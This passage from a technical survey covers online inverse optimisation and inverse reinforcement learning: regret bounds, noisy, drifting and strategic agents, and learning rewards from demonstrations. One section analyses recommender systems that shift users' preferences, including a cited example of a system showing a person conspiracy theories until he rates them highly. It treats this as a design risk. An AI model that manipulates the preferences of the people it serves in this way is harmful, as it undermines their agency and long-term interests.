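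Corruption bounds cover rounds in which the condition fails. In the cutting-plane game, a bad choice can make the learner's loss r_t = (w* − w_t)·v_t negative. Let C be the total magnitude of these negative losses. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* proves that the variable-metric method's positive losses sum to at most 14d + 6C in the unit ball. The regret against observed choices is at most twice that.

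To get this bound, the designer must know an upper limit on C and reduce the step size accordingly. The method's regret is finite because its estimate can travel only a finite distance. Misleading choices could therefore push the estimate too far from w* to ever get back, and the method would then lose utility forever, even if the agent chose perfectly. Halving the original step constants is enough for any C up to about 2.3d.

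Gupta and colleagues state a bound of order √d + C for their method, which does not require knowing C. Their proof changes only in the step for revoked updates. Previously, the squared distance to w* fell by at least α r_t after such an update. Now it falls by at least α r_t when r_t is positive and rises by at most 3α|r_t| when r_t is negative. No learner can improve on the order √d + C in the game.

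A suboptimal choice adds nothing to C if it is at least as good as the recommendation. Otherwise, it adds at most the agent's loss divided by the distance between the two options. For example, a loss of 0.01 adds at most 0.01 if the options are 1 apart, but can add up to 0.5 if they are 0.02 apart. An agent that often confuses very similar options can therefore have a large C and a small D_T, so the bounds in terms of D_T suit it better.

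### A small loss in every round

Suppose an agent with ten features loses 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds, so D_T = 100. The table shows the order of each bound on the regret against observed choices, without constants, for this run and for one of a million rounds with the same loss per round.

| Method | D_T = 0, T = 10,000 | D_T = 100, T = 10,000 | D_T = 10,000, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
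| MetaGrad | 92 | 188 | 1,314 |
| Sakaue's mixture | 3 | 21 | 181 |

In the unit ball, the constant for gradient steps is 4, so the learner using them falls short of the agent's actual choices by at most 400 in total over 10,000 rounds, or 0.04 per round. Its average shortfall from the best options is at most 0.05. The constants for the other two methods are unspecified, so their figures only show how the bounds scale. When the agent loses a fixed amount per round, all three bounds grow roughly like √T, and MetaGrad no longer has a logarithmic advantage over gradient steps.

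None of these methods guarantees that the learner will correct the agent's mistakes. Suppose every menu contains (1, 0) and (0, 0.7625), and the agent always takes (1, 0). If w* = (0.6, 0.8), the two options are worth 0.60 and 0.61, so the agent loses 0.01 each time. If w* = (0.8, 0.6), they are worth 0.80 and about 0.46, so the agent chooses optimally. The learner sees the same data in both cases. Over 10,000 rounds, always recommending (1, 0) would lose 100 in total utility relative to the best choices in the first case and nothing in the second, while always recommending (0, 0.7625) would lose nothing in the first case and 3,425 in the second.

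The learner may still do better than the agent if the agent's mistakes are irregular. If the agent chooses the better option on most similar menus and errs on a few, the learner gets enough evidence to recommend the better option every time, and the regret against observed choices can then be negative. The bounds don't guarantee this, because they depend only on the total D_T, not on the pattern of mistakes.

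Independent random errors can be much less harmful than worst-case errors. In contextual search, Sakaue considers "too high" or "too low" answers that are wrong with probability p below one half. The expected total error is of order √d/(1 − 2p)² over any number of rounds, which is the best possible. This bound does not carry over directly to choices, because each answer in contextual search compares the hidden value with the learner's guess, while a choice between two options shows only which one the agent prefers.

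### Telling noise from a wrong model

A learner may keep making mistakes because the choices it observes are noisy or because its designer gave it the wrong features, menus or form of utility. The average loss alone can't distinguish these causes, since any of them can keep the loss above zero for every fixed estimate of the utility function.

The simplest way to detect errors in the records is to look for negative suboptimality losses, which the learner can compute without knowing w*. A negative loss proves that the recorded choice is not on the recorded menu, so either the choice or the menu is wrong. Chen and Kılınç-Karzan note that negative losses can occur with noisy data. A non-negative loss doesn't prove that the record is right.

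Repeated menus are also informative, unless the agent chooses without error. If the agent's recorded choice varies while the menu and circumstances stay the same, some noise is likely, unless the options are tied. If the agent makes the same choice each time and no weight vector can explain it together with the other choices, the model is probably wrong. An agent that reliably takes a over b, b over c and c over a has no fixed utility function over these options, so better features of the options alone would not help.

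When menus seldom repeat, the designer can fix the scale of the weights, fit one weight vector to a batch of rounds by minimising the total suboptimality loss, and then examine the rounds where the loss is still large. Random slips should mostly occur between options of similar value and be unrelated to the circumstances. If the losses cluster on weekends, on expensive menus or among options from one supplier, the model probably lacks a feature. The designer can add the suspected feature, refit the weights and test them on rounds left out of the fit. A clear fall in the loss on those rounds suggests that the original model was wrong, while an improvement only on the fitted rounds suggests that the new feature is fitting noise. Losses that rise steadily over time may mean that the agent's tastes have changed.

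These checks can't detect mistakes that look like preferences. The agent that always takes (1, 0) in the example above passes all of them, because the vector (0.8, 0.6) explains every choice. People make many systematic mistakes of this kind, and correcting them requires information beyond their choices.

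## Agents whose utility changes or who respond to the learner

The bounds for noisy and suboptimal choices still compare every choice with a single utility vector w*, which doesn't change over time or in response to the learner. Real agents often don't fit this assumption. A viewer's tastes change, a new advertiser doesn't yet know what a click is worth, a shopper holds out for a lower price, and a recommender can alter what its users like.

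### Tastes that drift

Let w*_t be the agent's utility vector in round t. If w*_t can change without limit, no learner can succeed. Suppose every menu contains e_1 and −e_1, and a coin flip before each round sets w*_t to one of them. The agent takes the option worth 1. The learner must recommend an option before it sees the choice, so it is wrong half the time, and its shortfall is 2 when it is wrong. Every method therefore has an expected shortfall of 1 in each round, because the agent's choice reveals that round's utility vector but gives no information about the next one.

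Learning is possible if the utility moves only a limited distance in total. Let the path length P be the sum of the distances ‖w*_{t+1} − w*_t‖ over the run. Gradient steps with a constant step size η satisfy the same inequality as before, with w*_t in place of w*:

e_t ≤ (‖w_t − w*_t‖² − ‖w_{t+1} − w*_t‖²)/(2η) + η‖g_t‖²/2.

With a fixed w*, the squared distances cancelled from one round to the next. Now round t ends with the distance from w_{t+1} to w*_t, and round t + 1 begins with the distance from w_{t+1} to w*_{t+1}. These two distances differ by at most ‖w*_{t+1} − w*_t‖ and neither exceeds L, so their squares differ by at most 2L‖w*_{t+1} − w*_t‖. Summing over all rounds gives

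Σ e_t ≤ (L² + 2LP)/(2η) + ηK₂²T/2.

With the usual step size, L/(K₂√T), the bound is K₂(L + P)√T. A learner that knows P can use the larger step √(L² + 2LP)/(K₂√T), which lowers the bound to K₂√((L² + 2LP)T). In the unit ball, with P = 10 and T = 10,000, the two bounds are 2,400 and about 1,327. The average error goes to zero with the usual step if P grows more slowly than √T, and with the larger step if P grows more slowly than T.

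Bärmann and colleagues give the first rate, of order P√T, for objectives that change over time, citing a theorem of Zinkevich. (The formula in their lemma contains the square of the path length, which would not give this rate.) They also tested multiplicative weights on a street map of Chicago. A new driver took the fastest route every five minutes, for 60 drivers in all, and the learner had to infer the travel times. When congestion gradually doubled travel times on the busiest roads over half an hour and later eased, the learner did almost as well as with constant times. When travel times on the same roads suddenly rose a thousandfold, the shortfall jumped and then fell quickly, but its average after 60 drivers was still about eight times as high as without congestion.

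In another of their experiments, a delivery company's costs and revenues varied randomly around fixed averages in every round. The average shortfall fell at first, then levelled off above zero. The learner could learn the averages in this experiment, whereas in the coin-flip example the average utility vector is zero, so there is nothing to learn.

Methods that give new observations less weight over time adapt slowly when the agent's utility changes. Suppose the agent prefers e_1 to −e_1 for 10,000 rounds and then reverses its preference, while the learner's estimate is e_1. With the step size 1/√t, each mistake moves the estimate by only about 0.02, so the learner makes about 50 mistakes before it changes its recommendation. With a constant step of 0.1, it would make five or six. With Kitaoka's rule, which shrinks the step only after a mistake, it would make one if it had made a single mistake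 before the change.

Second-order methods have a similar problem, because their matrices shorten steps in any direction the learner has already corrected many times. Methods that keep the set of utility vectors consistent with all past choices can fail altogether. If the ratio w_2/w_1 in the running example moves to 2, it falls outside the range of 1.2 to 1.6 that the first three choices allow, and a later choice may leave the set empty.

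To detect drift, the designer can fit separate weight vectors to early and recent choices. If each fits its own period well but neither fits the other period, tastes have probably changed, since random mistakes would be spread across both periods. The simplest remedies are a constant step size or a window that drops old rounds. A shorter window adapts faster but leaves more of the weights undetermined.

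### Agents that are still learning

An agent may have fixed tastes but not know them yet. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) studies advertisers who bid for places beside search results and pay for each click. The search company sees the bids but not what a click is worth to the advertiser. Economists usually infer this value by assuming that every bid is a best response to the other bids. Nekipelov and colleagues assume only that the advertiser's bids did almost as well, on average, as repeating any single bid throughout would have.

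Let ε be the most that the advertiser lost per auction by this standard, and v its value per click. Each alternative bid then gives a linear inequality:

v × (extra clicks per auction) ≤ (extra cost per auction) + ε.

Suppose a higher bid would have brought 0.02 more clicks and cost 0.03 more, and a lower bid would have brought 0.01 fewer clicks and cost 0.01 less. If ε is zero, v lies between 1 and 1.5. If ε is 0.005, v lies between 0.5 and 1.75. The data therefore determine a set of pairs (v, ε), and the analyst must decide how much error to allow.

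In Microsoft's auction data, Nekipelov and colleagues found that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below their estimated value. Some listings had almost no error, but most had errors well above zero, which suggested that the advertisers were still learning how to bid on them.

The true values were unknown there, so the estimates could not be checked against them. Nisan and Noti (2016) made this check possible in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* by assigning the values themselves. They had 120 people bid in groups of five over 1,500 simulated auctions. They dropped the first half of each session as a learning phase and estimated each player's value as the one that gave the lowest regret. These estimates were at least as accurate as those from equilibrium methods, but every method did poorly for players with the lowest value. Those players lost more than 50% of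 what the best fixed bid would have earned, compared with less than 6% for players with the highest value. The lowest-value players kept overbidding, perhaps because rational play meant accepting the worst positions. A large ε may therefore indicate a persistent bias rather than an early stage of learning.

In *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, Lomys and Magnolfi apply the same kind of assumption to data that AI agents generate in online marketplaces and auctions.

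A learner that only needs to predict or recommend choices can avoid estimating the agent's values precisely. In *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* by Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2019), an agent chooses among k options whose average rewards it has to discover. The options' costs change every round, and both the agent and the learner see them. The learner never sees the rewards, but it is given a bound f(t) on the agent's total loss over the first t rounds. It keeps every set of average rewards that is consistent with the agent's choices and this bound, and picks the option that is best under the largest share of these sets. Its regret is of order k⁴(f(T) + 1) ln T after T rounds.

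Gradient steps often have a much smaller regret bound than the method of Alaei and colleagues. The agent's total loss is its cumulative suboptimality D_T, so the earlier result for suboptimal agents applies, with one unknown weight per option and the cost as the known part of the utility. If the values lie between 0 and 1, the regret against the best choices is at most √(2kT) + f(T). With ten options and 10,000 rounds, this is 447 + f(T), while the k⁴ in the bound of Alaei and colleagues is already 10,000. Ignoring constants, their bound becomes smaller only after more than two billion rounds. Gradient steps also don't require the learner to know f.

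If the options and their rewards never change, a learner can do well by repeating the agent's previous action. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that this gives regret of at most 1 + f(T). They also prove that no method can guarantee recovering the rewards themselves from such an agent, because an agent that settles on option A does so whether B is slightly worse or much worse.

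They do obtain a positive result for a Boltzmann agent, which picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its estimated reward). If β is 1 and the agent ends up choosing A 73% of the time and B 27%, A must be worth about 1 more than B. The learner can infer the size of this gap only because the agent never stops choosing the worse option, which lowers its average reward by about 0.27 per round.

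The learner can also pay the agent to try particular options. Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *When the Agent Learns Too*, give the example of an electricity company that pays an operator of household batteries to reserve storage. The company sees how much storage the operator reserves but not the operator's profit. Each payment adds a known amount to an option's utility, so the company can vary the payments to learn how much the options differ in utility. Dogan et al. prove that the company's estimates converge on the operator's expected rewards if the operator's mistakes become rare enough. But an operator that understood how the company sets its payments would have a reason to conceal its profits.

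### Agents that hide what they want

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies this incentive in its simplest form. In each round, a seller offers an item at a price to the same buyer, who accepts or rejects it. A truthful buyer accepts any price below her value v. A strategic buyer may reject such a price because she expects a lower one later. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) points out that if the seller searches for v by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, a single lie can bring the price below v/2.

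Ordinary regret does not measure the revenue a seller loses to a strategic buyer. If the buyer accepts only prices of 0.01 or less, 0.01 is the best fixed price in hindsight, and a seller that charges it has almost no regret. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed therefore define strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer.

Their simplest remedy starts at a price of 1 and lowers it slightly after each rejection, never raising it again. With 10,000 rounds, each rejection multiplies the price by 100/101. Suppose the buyer's value is 0.5 and she counts a gain in the next round as γ times the same gain now. She accepts once waiting another round would cost her more than the lower price would save. This gives the following outcomes:

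| Buyer | Rejections before she accepts | Price from then on | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 70 | 0.498 | 4,948 |
| Strategic, γ = 0.9 | 79 | 0.456 | 4,520 |
| Strategic, γ = 0.999 | 310 | 0.046 | 443 |

The method works against an impatient buyer and fails against a patient one. No other method can fully solve this problem, because the lower bound on strategic regret rises with the buyer's patience. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) gives this bound as one twelfth of the sum of the buyer's discount factors. If she doesn't discount at all, the regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

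The seller can't detect the deception from these choices alone, because the patient buyer in the last row behaves exactly like a truthful buyer who values the item at 0.046. To detect it, the seller needs some choices that cannot affect later prices. In a second method from the 2013 paper, the seller tries out prices for a while and then charges the most profitable one for the rest of the phase. The buyer has no reason to lie in that second part, so if she then accepts a price she rejected during the trial, she was probably lying earlier.

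Random prices also make lying expensive, because a lie costs the buyer the difference between the price and her value. If trial prices are uniform between 0 and 1, lying would cost her more than 0.05 on at least 90% of trials.

A seller may not need to know a buyer's full utility function to maximize profit. *Online Learning and Profit Maximization from Revealed Preferences* (Amin, Cummings and colleagues, 2014) gives a pricing method for a buyer with linear utility and a fixed budget. The method never learns the utility weights of goods that the buyer would purchase at every permitted price, because those weights don't affect the best prices.

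Roth, Ullman and Wu (2015), in *Watch and Learn*, maximise profit without estimating the utility function. In one of their examples, the buyer values x units at √x and each unit costs the seller 1. At price p she buys 1/(4p²) units, so the profit is 1/(4p) − 1/(4p²), which is not concave in p and is therefore hard to maximise by standard methods when there are many goods. As a function of quantity, the profit is √x/2 − x, which is concave and highest at 1/16 of a unit. The seller therefore searches over quantities, adjusting the price until the buyer purchases the quantity it wants to test. The buyer takes her best bundle at each price and doesn't try to influence later prices, although Chen and Kılınç-Karzan class her as strategic. They are right that achieving the seller's objective doesn't guarantee that the seller understands the buyer.

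The same separation appears in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* by Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), where spammers alter their emails to get past a filter. The filter scores an email with features z as b·z, and a spammer whose natural email has features x sends the z that maximises b·z minus the cost of the changes. If this cost is c‖z − x‖², the spammer sends x + b/(2c). With one feature and b = 1, an email with z = 3 could come from x = 2.5 and c = 1, or from x = 2 and c = 0.5, and the learner never finds out which. It can still keep its Stackelberg regret low, meaning it filters almost as well as the best fixed filter would have once spammers had adapted to it.

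A designer who wants to infer the agent's utility accurately has to either accept a biased estimate or change the agent's incentives, for instance by committing not to use the observed choices to set prices.

### Recommendations that change the agent's tastes

The learner can also cause the drift, and low regret may then result from changing the agent's preferences rather than learning them. Suppose every menu contains e_1 and −e_1, and the agent starts with w*_1 = e_1. The learner always recommends −e_1, and each recommendation moves the agent's utility vector a tenth of the way towards −e_1. After seven rounds the agent prefers −e_1. Total regret, measured by the agent's utility in each round, is about 6.9 however long the run lasts, although the learner has learned nothing. Measured by the agent's original utility, the loss is 2 in every round.

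*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal model of cases where an AI can change a person's reward function. The model includes the person's cognitive state as well as the state of the world. Her cognitive state determines how she evaluates what happens, and the AI's actions can change it. In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 at first, but at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist.

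A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will always show him the theories if it plans more than two rounds ahead. Over ten rounds, it gets −100 once and then a total of 900. Recommenders that maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective. A system that maximises Bob's initial ratings would not show him the theories, but if he already believed them when it first learned his tastes, it would keep showing them to him forever. Using the original w* as the standard can therefore lock in preferences that the person would have outgrown.

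Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such a system. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the best action. They also point out that the same mathematical structure can describe influence that seems welcome, such as a teacher getting a student to enjoy a subject. Choosing an objective therefore requires judging which influences are legitimate, and this judgement can't be learned from any record of choices.

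The learners described so far don't plan ahead, so they have no incentive to give up utility now to make the agent easier to please later. They can still change the agent's tastes by accident, though, and Carroll and colleagues find that shortening a system's planning horizon can create other incentives to influence people.

Choices alone can't show whether the learner caused a change in tastes. The designer can randomly vary the recommendations and test whether people who saw different ones later make different choices from the same menus. This test can detect influence on individuals but can miss changes that spread from one user to another.

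Papers from 2026 address which kinds of influence on people's preferences to allow. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring how a system affects the development of people's preferences and limiting influence that undermines their agency or long-term interests. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns of the opposite error, in which a system tied closely to a user's past preferences becomes less suitable as the user and society change. The risk of harmful influence grows as inference improves. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning each person's preferences but acknowledges that a system that does this well can also identify which arguments and emotional appeals would change them.

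## From single choices to sequences of actions: inverse reinforcement learning

The agents described so far make one choice per round. A driver makes a series of choices, and each turn affects which roads are open next. Researchers describe such problems as Markov decision processes, which have a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy names an action for every state. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring the reward from an agent's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it formally in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

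### A policy as an option on a menu

Let w*(s) be the reward in state s, and s_k the state after k moves. Amin and colleagues assume that a reward arrives after each move, so the value of a policy is

(1 − γ) E[w*(s_1) + γ w*(s_2) + γ² w*(s_3) + …].

The factor 1 − γ turns the sum into a weighted average. The expected reward after k moves is the sum over all states of w*(s) times the probability of being in s at that point. Collecting the terms for each state gives

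value = Σ_s w*(s) × [(1 − γ) Σ_k γ^(k−1) Pr(s_k = s)] = w*·x.

The bracketed expression is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s. The vector x of these shares is the policy's occupancy vector, and its entries sum to 1. A learner that knows the environment can compute x = (1 − γ) μP(I − γP)⁻¹, where the row vector μ holds the starting probabilities and the matrix P holds the transition probabilities under the policy.

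Suppose a driver can use a main road or a quiet street. She starts on the main road, and every minute she can stay where she is or switch. Her reward vector is w* = (0.2, 0.5), with the main road first, and γ = ½, so successive minutes have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

| Policy | Roads after each move | Occupancy vector | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the main road | Main, main, main, … | (1, 0) | 0.20 |
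| Turn off and stay on the quiet street | Quiet, quiet, quiet, … | (0, 1) | 0.50 |
| Switch every minute | Quiet, main, quiet, … | (1/3, 2/3) | 0.40 |

Under the last policy, the driver would spend 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3 of the discounted time on the quiet street. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing from a menu of three vectors, and the driver picks (0, 1).

Real problems have far more policies to choose from. With 20 states and three actions there are about 3.5 billion, but a planning algorithm can find the best one for given rewards without listing them all, so the algorithm can serve as the linear optimisation oracle. The earlier regret bounds do not depend on the number of options. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features of each state, the discounted average of those features replaces the occupancy vector, and d is the number of features rather than the number of states.

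### Why one environment is not enough

Krishnamurthy writes the classical problem as a set of linear inequalities. In reward form, an observed policy with transition matrix P_π is optimal under w if, for every action a with transition matrix P_a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ w ≥ 0 in every state.

Each inequality means that taking action a once, and following the policy afterwards, would be no better than following the policy throughout. For the driver, they all reduce to w_2 ≥ w_1, which the vectors (0.2, 0.5), (−1, 1) and (0, 0) all satisfy. Ng and Russell chose among such rewards by using a linear program to find one that separates the observed policy from the alternatives as much as possible. The data don't favour that reward over the others.

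Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sought only a policy that performs as well as the expert's, without trying to recover the reward. Their algorithm finds the reward weights under which the expert outperforms all the policies found so far by the widest margin, adds the best policy for those weights to the list, and repeats until the margin is at most ε. Some mixture of the listed policies then has expected features within ε of the expert's, so its value is within ε of the expert's under any weight vector of length at most 1.

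The learner has to estimate the expert's features from sampled trajectories. With ten features, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible value and 95% confidence, the guarantee requires about 12,000 trajectories. The guarantee also covers only the environment in which the expert gave the demonstrations. A policy for one city's streets is of little use in another city, though the driver's reward might still apply there.

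### When two rewards are equivalent

Adding the same number c to the reward in every state raises the value of every policy by c, because the entries of an occupancy vector sum to 1. Amin and colleagues prove that this is the only change to the reward that never affects behaviour, if tasks can have any dynamics and any known additional reward.

To see why, suppose that w − w′ has different values in states i and j. If we add the known task reward −w′, every policy is equally good under w′, but one of the two states is better than the other under w. In an environment where the agent can either stay in one of these states or move permanently to the other, only one choice is optimal under w.

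The learner can therefore fix the reward of one reference state at 0 without loss of generality. In the driver example, the main road's reward is set to 0, so the learner only has to learn the quiet street's reward, which is 0.3. Doubling these rewards would change the predicted choices, because the known task rewards fix the scale.

### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

Amin and colleagues study a learner that acts for a person whose own reward, w*, is the same in every task. Each task adds a known reward, b_t. In their example, a car's designer can easily reward it for completing a parallel parking manoeuvre, but w* includes the courtesy of not boxing in neighbouring cars. Each weight in w* lies between −1 and 1.

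1. A task arrives with a known environment and a known reward b_t.
2. The learner proposes a policy with occupancy vector x̂_t.
3. The person compares it with her own best policy, x_t. If the loss (w* + b_t)·(x_t − x̂_t) is at most ε, she does nothing.
4. If the loss is larger, the round counts as a mistake and she demonstrates x_t.

An adversary may choose the tasks. The person has to judge every proposal, but only needs to notice whether it is bad enough to correct. Amin and colleagues write that a fault she fails to notice should arguably not count as a mistake.

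If a task gives the driver an extra 0.2 on the main road, the quiet street is still better for her, at 0.5 against 0.4. A learner with the estimate (0.3, 0.4) would stay on the main road, which it values at 0.5 against 0.4 for the quiet street. That choice would lose her 0.1, more than ε = 0.05, so she would demonstrate the quiet street.

The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains w* and uses its centre c_t as the estimate, so it plans with the reward c_t + b_t. After a mistake, the two policies satisfy

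(w* + b_t)·(x_t − x̂_t) > ε and (c_t + b_t)·(x_t − x̂_t) ≤ 0.

Subtracting removes the task reward and gives (w* − c_t)·(x_t − x̂_t) > ε. The learner can therefore cut the ellipsoid through its centre, keep the half with (w − c_t)·(x_t − x̂_t) ≥ 0, and enclose it in the smallest possible ellipsoid. This multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))).

The volume cannot shrink forever. Any vector w that a cut removes satisfies (w* − w)·(x_t − x̂_t) > ε. The entries of x_t − x̂_t have absolute values that sum to at most 2, so w must differ from w* by more than ε/2 in some entry. Every candidate closer than that survives, and together these candidates contain a ball of radius ε/4. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d, so the number of mistakes is at most

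2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε),

which is of order d² log(d/ε). For ten weights and ε = 0.1, it is about 1,065.

For the lower bound, Amin and colleagues draw each weight at random between −1 and 1. In each phase the learner faces one task per weight, and chooses between an option worth nothing and one worth that weight plus a known task reward. The adversary sets the task reward so that, given everything revealed so far, the total is equally likely to be positive or negative. Any learner then chooses wrongly about half the time, and the person's answer only halves the range of that weight. This continues until the ranges are about as small as ε. The proof shows that the learner makes at least d/4 expected mistakes in each of about log₂(2/(5ε)) phases, so the lower bound is of order d log(1/ε). These tasks need only two actions per environment.

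### When the learner picks the tasks

A learner that designs its own tasks avoids the factor d by testing every weight at once. In the environment that Amin and colleagues construct, the agent starts in a random state other than the reference state. It can either stay in that state or move permanently to the reference state. The agent stays in state s if w*(s) + b_t(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative. The occupancy vector of the agent's policy shows whether the agent stays or leaves for every state.

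The learner then runs a binary search on all states in parallel. For the quiet street, whose weight is 0.3, it might try task rewards of 0, −0.5, −0.25 and −0.375. The driver stays, leaves, stays and leaves, so the weight must be between 0.25 and 0.375. On the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations are enough to learn the weights to within ε.

A learner that can set the task rewards but not change the environment is an intermediate case. If it sets b_t = −c_t, every policy is equally good under its own estimate, so the person's behaviour depends only on the learner's remaining error, w* − c_t. Amin and colleagues prove that on the order of d² log(d/ε) suitably chosen tasks identify the weights, but less accurately if the environment's occupancy vectors vary little in some direction. For example, if the driver could not leave the main road, the learner would learn nothing, because the driver would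 behave the same way under every task reward.

### Carrying over the 2026 regret bounds

The revocable variable-metric method of Gupta and colleagues can replace the ellipsoid. The derivation below extends their bound for the cutting-plane game to include the task reward and the tolerance ε.

Let p_t be the learner's estimate and δ_t = x_t − x̂_t. The learner plans with p_t + b_t, so after a mistake

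(p_t + b_t)·δ_t ≤ 0 and (w* + b_t)·δ_t > ε.

As before, subtraction removes b_t, and

(w* − p_t)·δ_t ≥ (w* + b_t)·δ_t > ε.

The vector δ_t/‖δ_t‖ is therefore a legal reply in the game. If the absolute values in each option's features sum to at most 1, then ‖δ_t‖ is at most 2, so each mistake adds more than ε/2 to the regret in the game. Weights between −1 and 1 form a vector of length at most √d. For a hidden point at most R from the origin, Gupta and colleagues limit the regret in the game to (51/8)R√d, which here is (51/8)d. With M mistakes,

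Mε/2 < (51/8)d, and therefore M < 12.75 d/ε.

When the options are policies and the weights are state rewards, the occupancy vectors are never more than √2 apart, which lowers the constant in the bound from 12.75 to about 9. If the reward is instead a weighted sum of d features, each between −1 and 1, ‖δ_t‖ can be as large as 2√d and the bound rises to 12.75 d^1.5/ε.

The bound of 12.75 d/ε is smaller than the ellipsoid's when 6.375/ε < (d + 1) ln(4√d/ε). This requires at least 12 weights at ε = 0.1 and at least 78 at ε = 0.01. The new bound grows more slowly with d but much faster as ε shrinks, so it suits problems with many weights and a coarse tolerance.

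If only the number of mistakes matters, the centroid rule has a better bound than either. Each cut through the centroid leaves at most 1 − 1/e of the volume, about 63%. The candidates start as a cube of volume 2^d, and the part that always survives has volume at least (ε/2)^d. The rule therefore makes at most about 2.2 d ln(4/ε) mistakes, the same order as the lower bound. Exact centroids, however, are again intractable to compute.

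| Bound on mistakes with 50 weights | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | 28,800 | 40,500 |
| Variable metric with revocation | 6,375 | 63,750 |
| Centroid, computed exactly | 402 | 653 |
| Lower limit for any learner | 25 | 62 |

The variable-metric method has the advantage of limiting the total loss. If the person demonstrates whenever a proposal falls short at all, the losses sum to at most 12.75 d, however many tasks there are. If the person instead tolerates losses below ε, the total has no such limit, because the learner could lose just under ε in every task and never receive a correction.

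### Dynamics, trajectories and planning

These guarantees assume that the learner knows how every action affects the state. Without this knowledge, it cannot compute the menu of options available to the agent. For example, if the learner's map doesn't show that the direct road was closed, it may attribute a driver's detour to her tastes. Abbeel and Ng's method can estimate features by simulation, but it still needs a simulator or model in which to train policies. Behavioural cloning fits the agent's actions by ordinary supervised learning. It needs no model of the environment, but it does not produce a reward that the learner could use elsewhere.

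A person also demonstrates single trajectories rather than occupancy vectors. Chance affects each trajectory, so one trajectory is weak evidence about a policy. In the trajectory version of repeated inverse reinforcement learning, the person therefore flags an action by the learner that is more than ε worse than the best one. She then shows what she would do from that state, because a demonstration from the start might never reach it.

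The learner averages a batch of these demonstrations before each cut, which raises the bound on mistakes to order d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The constants are very large. With ten states, ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula that Amin and colleagues print gives a batch size of 34, but the concentration inequality in their proof requires about 313,000. Anyone implementing the method needs the larger figure to get the guarantee, but could otherwise tune the batch size.

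The third difficulty is that the learner must solve a new planning problem for every task. Linear optimisation over a short menu is quick, but finding the best policy can be hard. An approximate planner is acceptable if its error is smaller than the tolerance ε. If the learner's policy is within κ of the best under p_t + b_t, the derivation above gives (w* − p_t)·δ_t > ε − κ, and the bound becomes 12.75 d/(ε − κ), so a planning error of half the tolerance doubles the bound.

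Dimanidis, Ok and Mohajerin Esfahani (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization*, keep planning out of the fitting step by learning a Q-function, which scores each action in a state by its immediate and later consequences. Each state then has its own small set of actions to choose from. They fit a quadratic Q-function by minimising the suboptimality loss, which remains convex. The designer already knows the costs, so the aim is to get a good controller from recorded data rather than to recover a hidden reward. Where possible, they first improve the recorded actions using what is known afterwards about disturbances such as wind.

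In a simulated drone task, the controller learned from 3,000 samples, while a standard method, conservative Q-learning, needed about ten times as many to match it. On two simulated robots, one walking and one hopping, the method without the hindsight step used 9,390 parameters, while each of the five other methods used more than 200,000. With small datasets, its final scores ranked third and fourth among the six methods. With a million samples, it scored lowest on both robots, so the small model seems to be an advantage mainly when data or computing time is limited. A Q-function depends on the environment's dynamics, so it transfers to a new environment less readily than a reward does.

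### Maximum-entropy and Bayesian methods

The methods above treat a demonstration as the agent's best policy. Maximum-entropy methods assume that the agent values some randomness in its actions, and so maximises w*·x + κH, where H is the expected entropy of its choices and κ > 0 sets how random they are. Better actions are then more likely, but worse ones still occur. The learner picks w to minimise

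max over policies of [w·x + κH] − w·x̄,

where x̄ is the average occupancy in the demonstrations. With κ = 0 this is the suboptimality loss. Its gradient is the occupancy that the learner predicts minus the one it observed, the same correction as x̂_t − x_t for single choices.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that with n independent demonstrations of a task of fixed length, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The mismatch between the agent's trajectories and the learner's, beyond what the best reward of the assumed form would leave, shrinks at the same rate. Earlier error bounds for inverse reinforcement learning shrank only in proportion to 1/√n. The result does not require the demonstrations to cover every state, but it assumes a single known environment, so it does not replace the bounds for adversarial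 tasks.

They also show that when actions have deterministic outcomes, minimising this loss is the same as finding the reward that makes the observed actions most likely. When outcomes are random, the two problems differ on a finite sample, and the maximum-likelihood version is generally not convex. It is still unknown whether any method is both fast to compute and as accurate as possible in that case.

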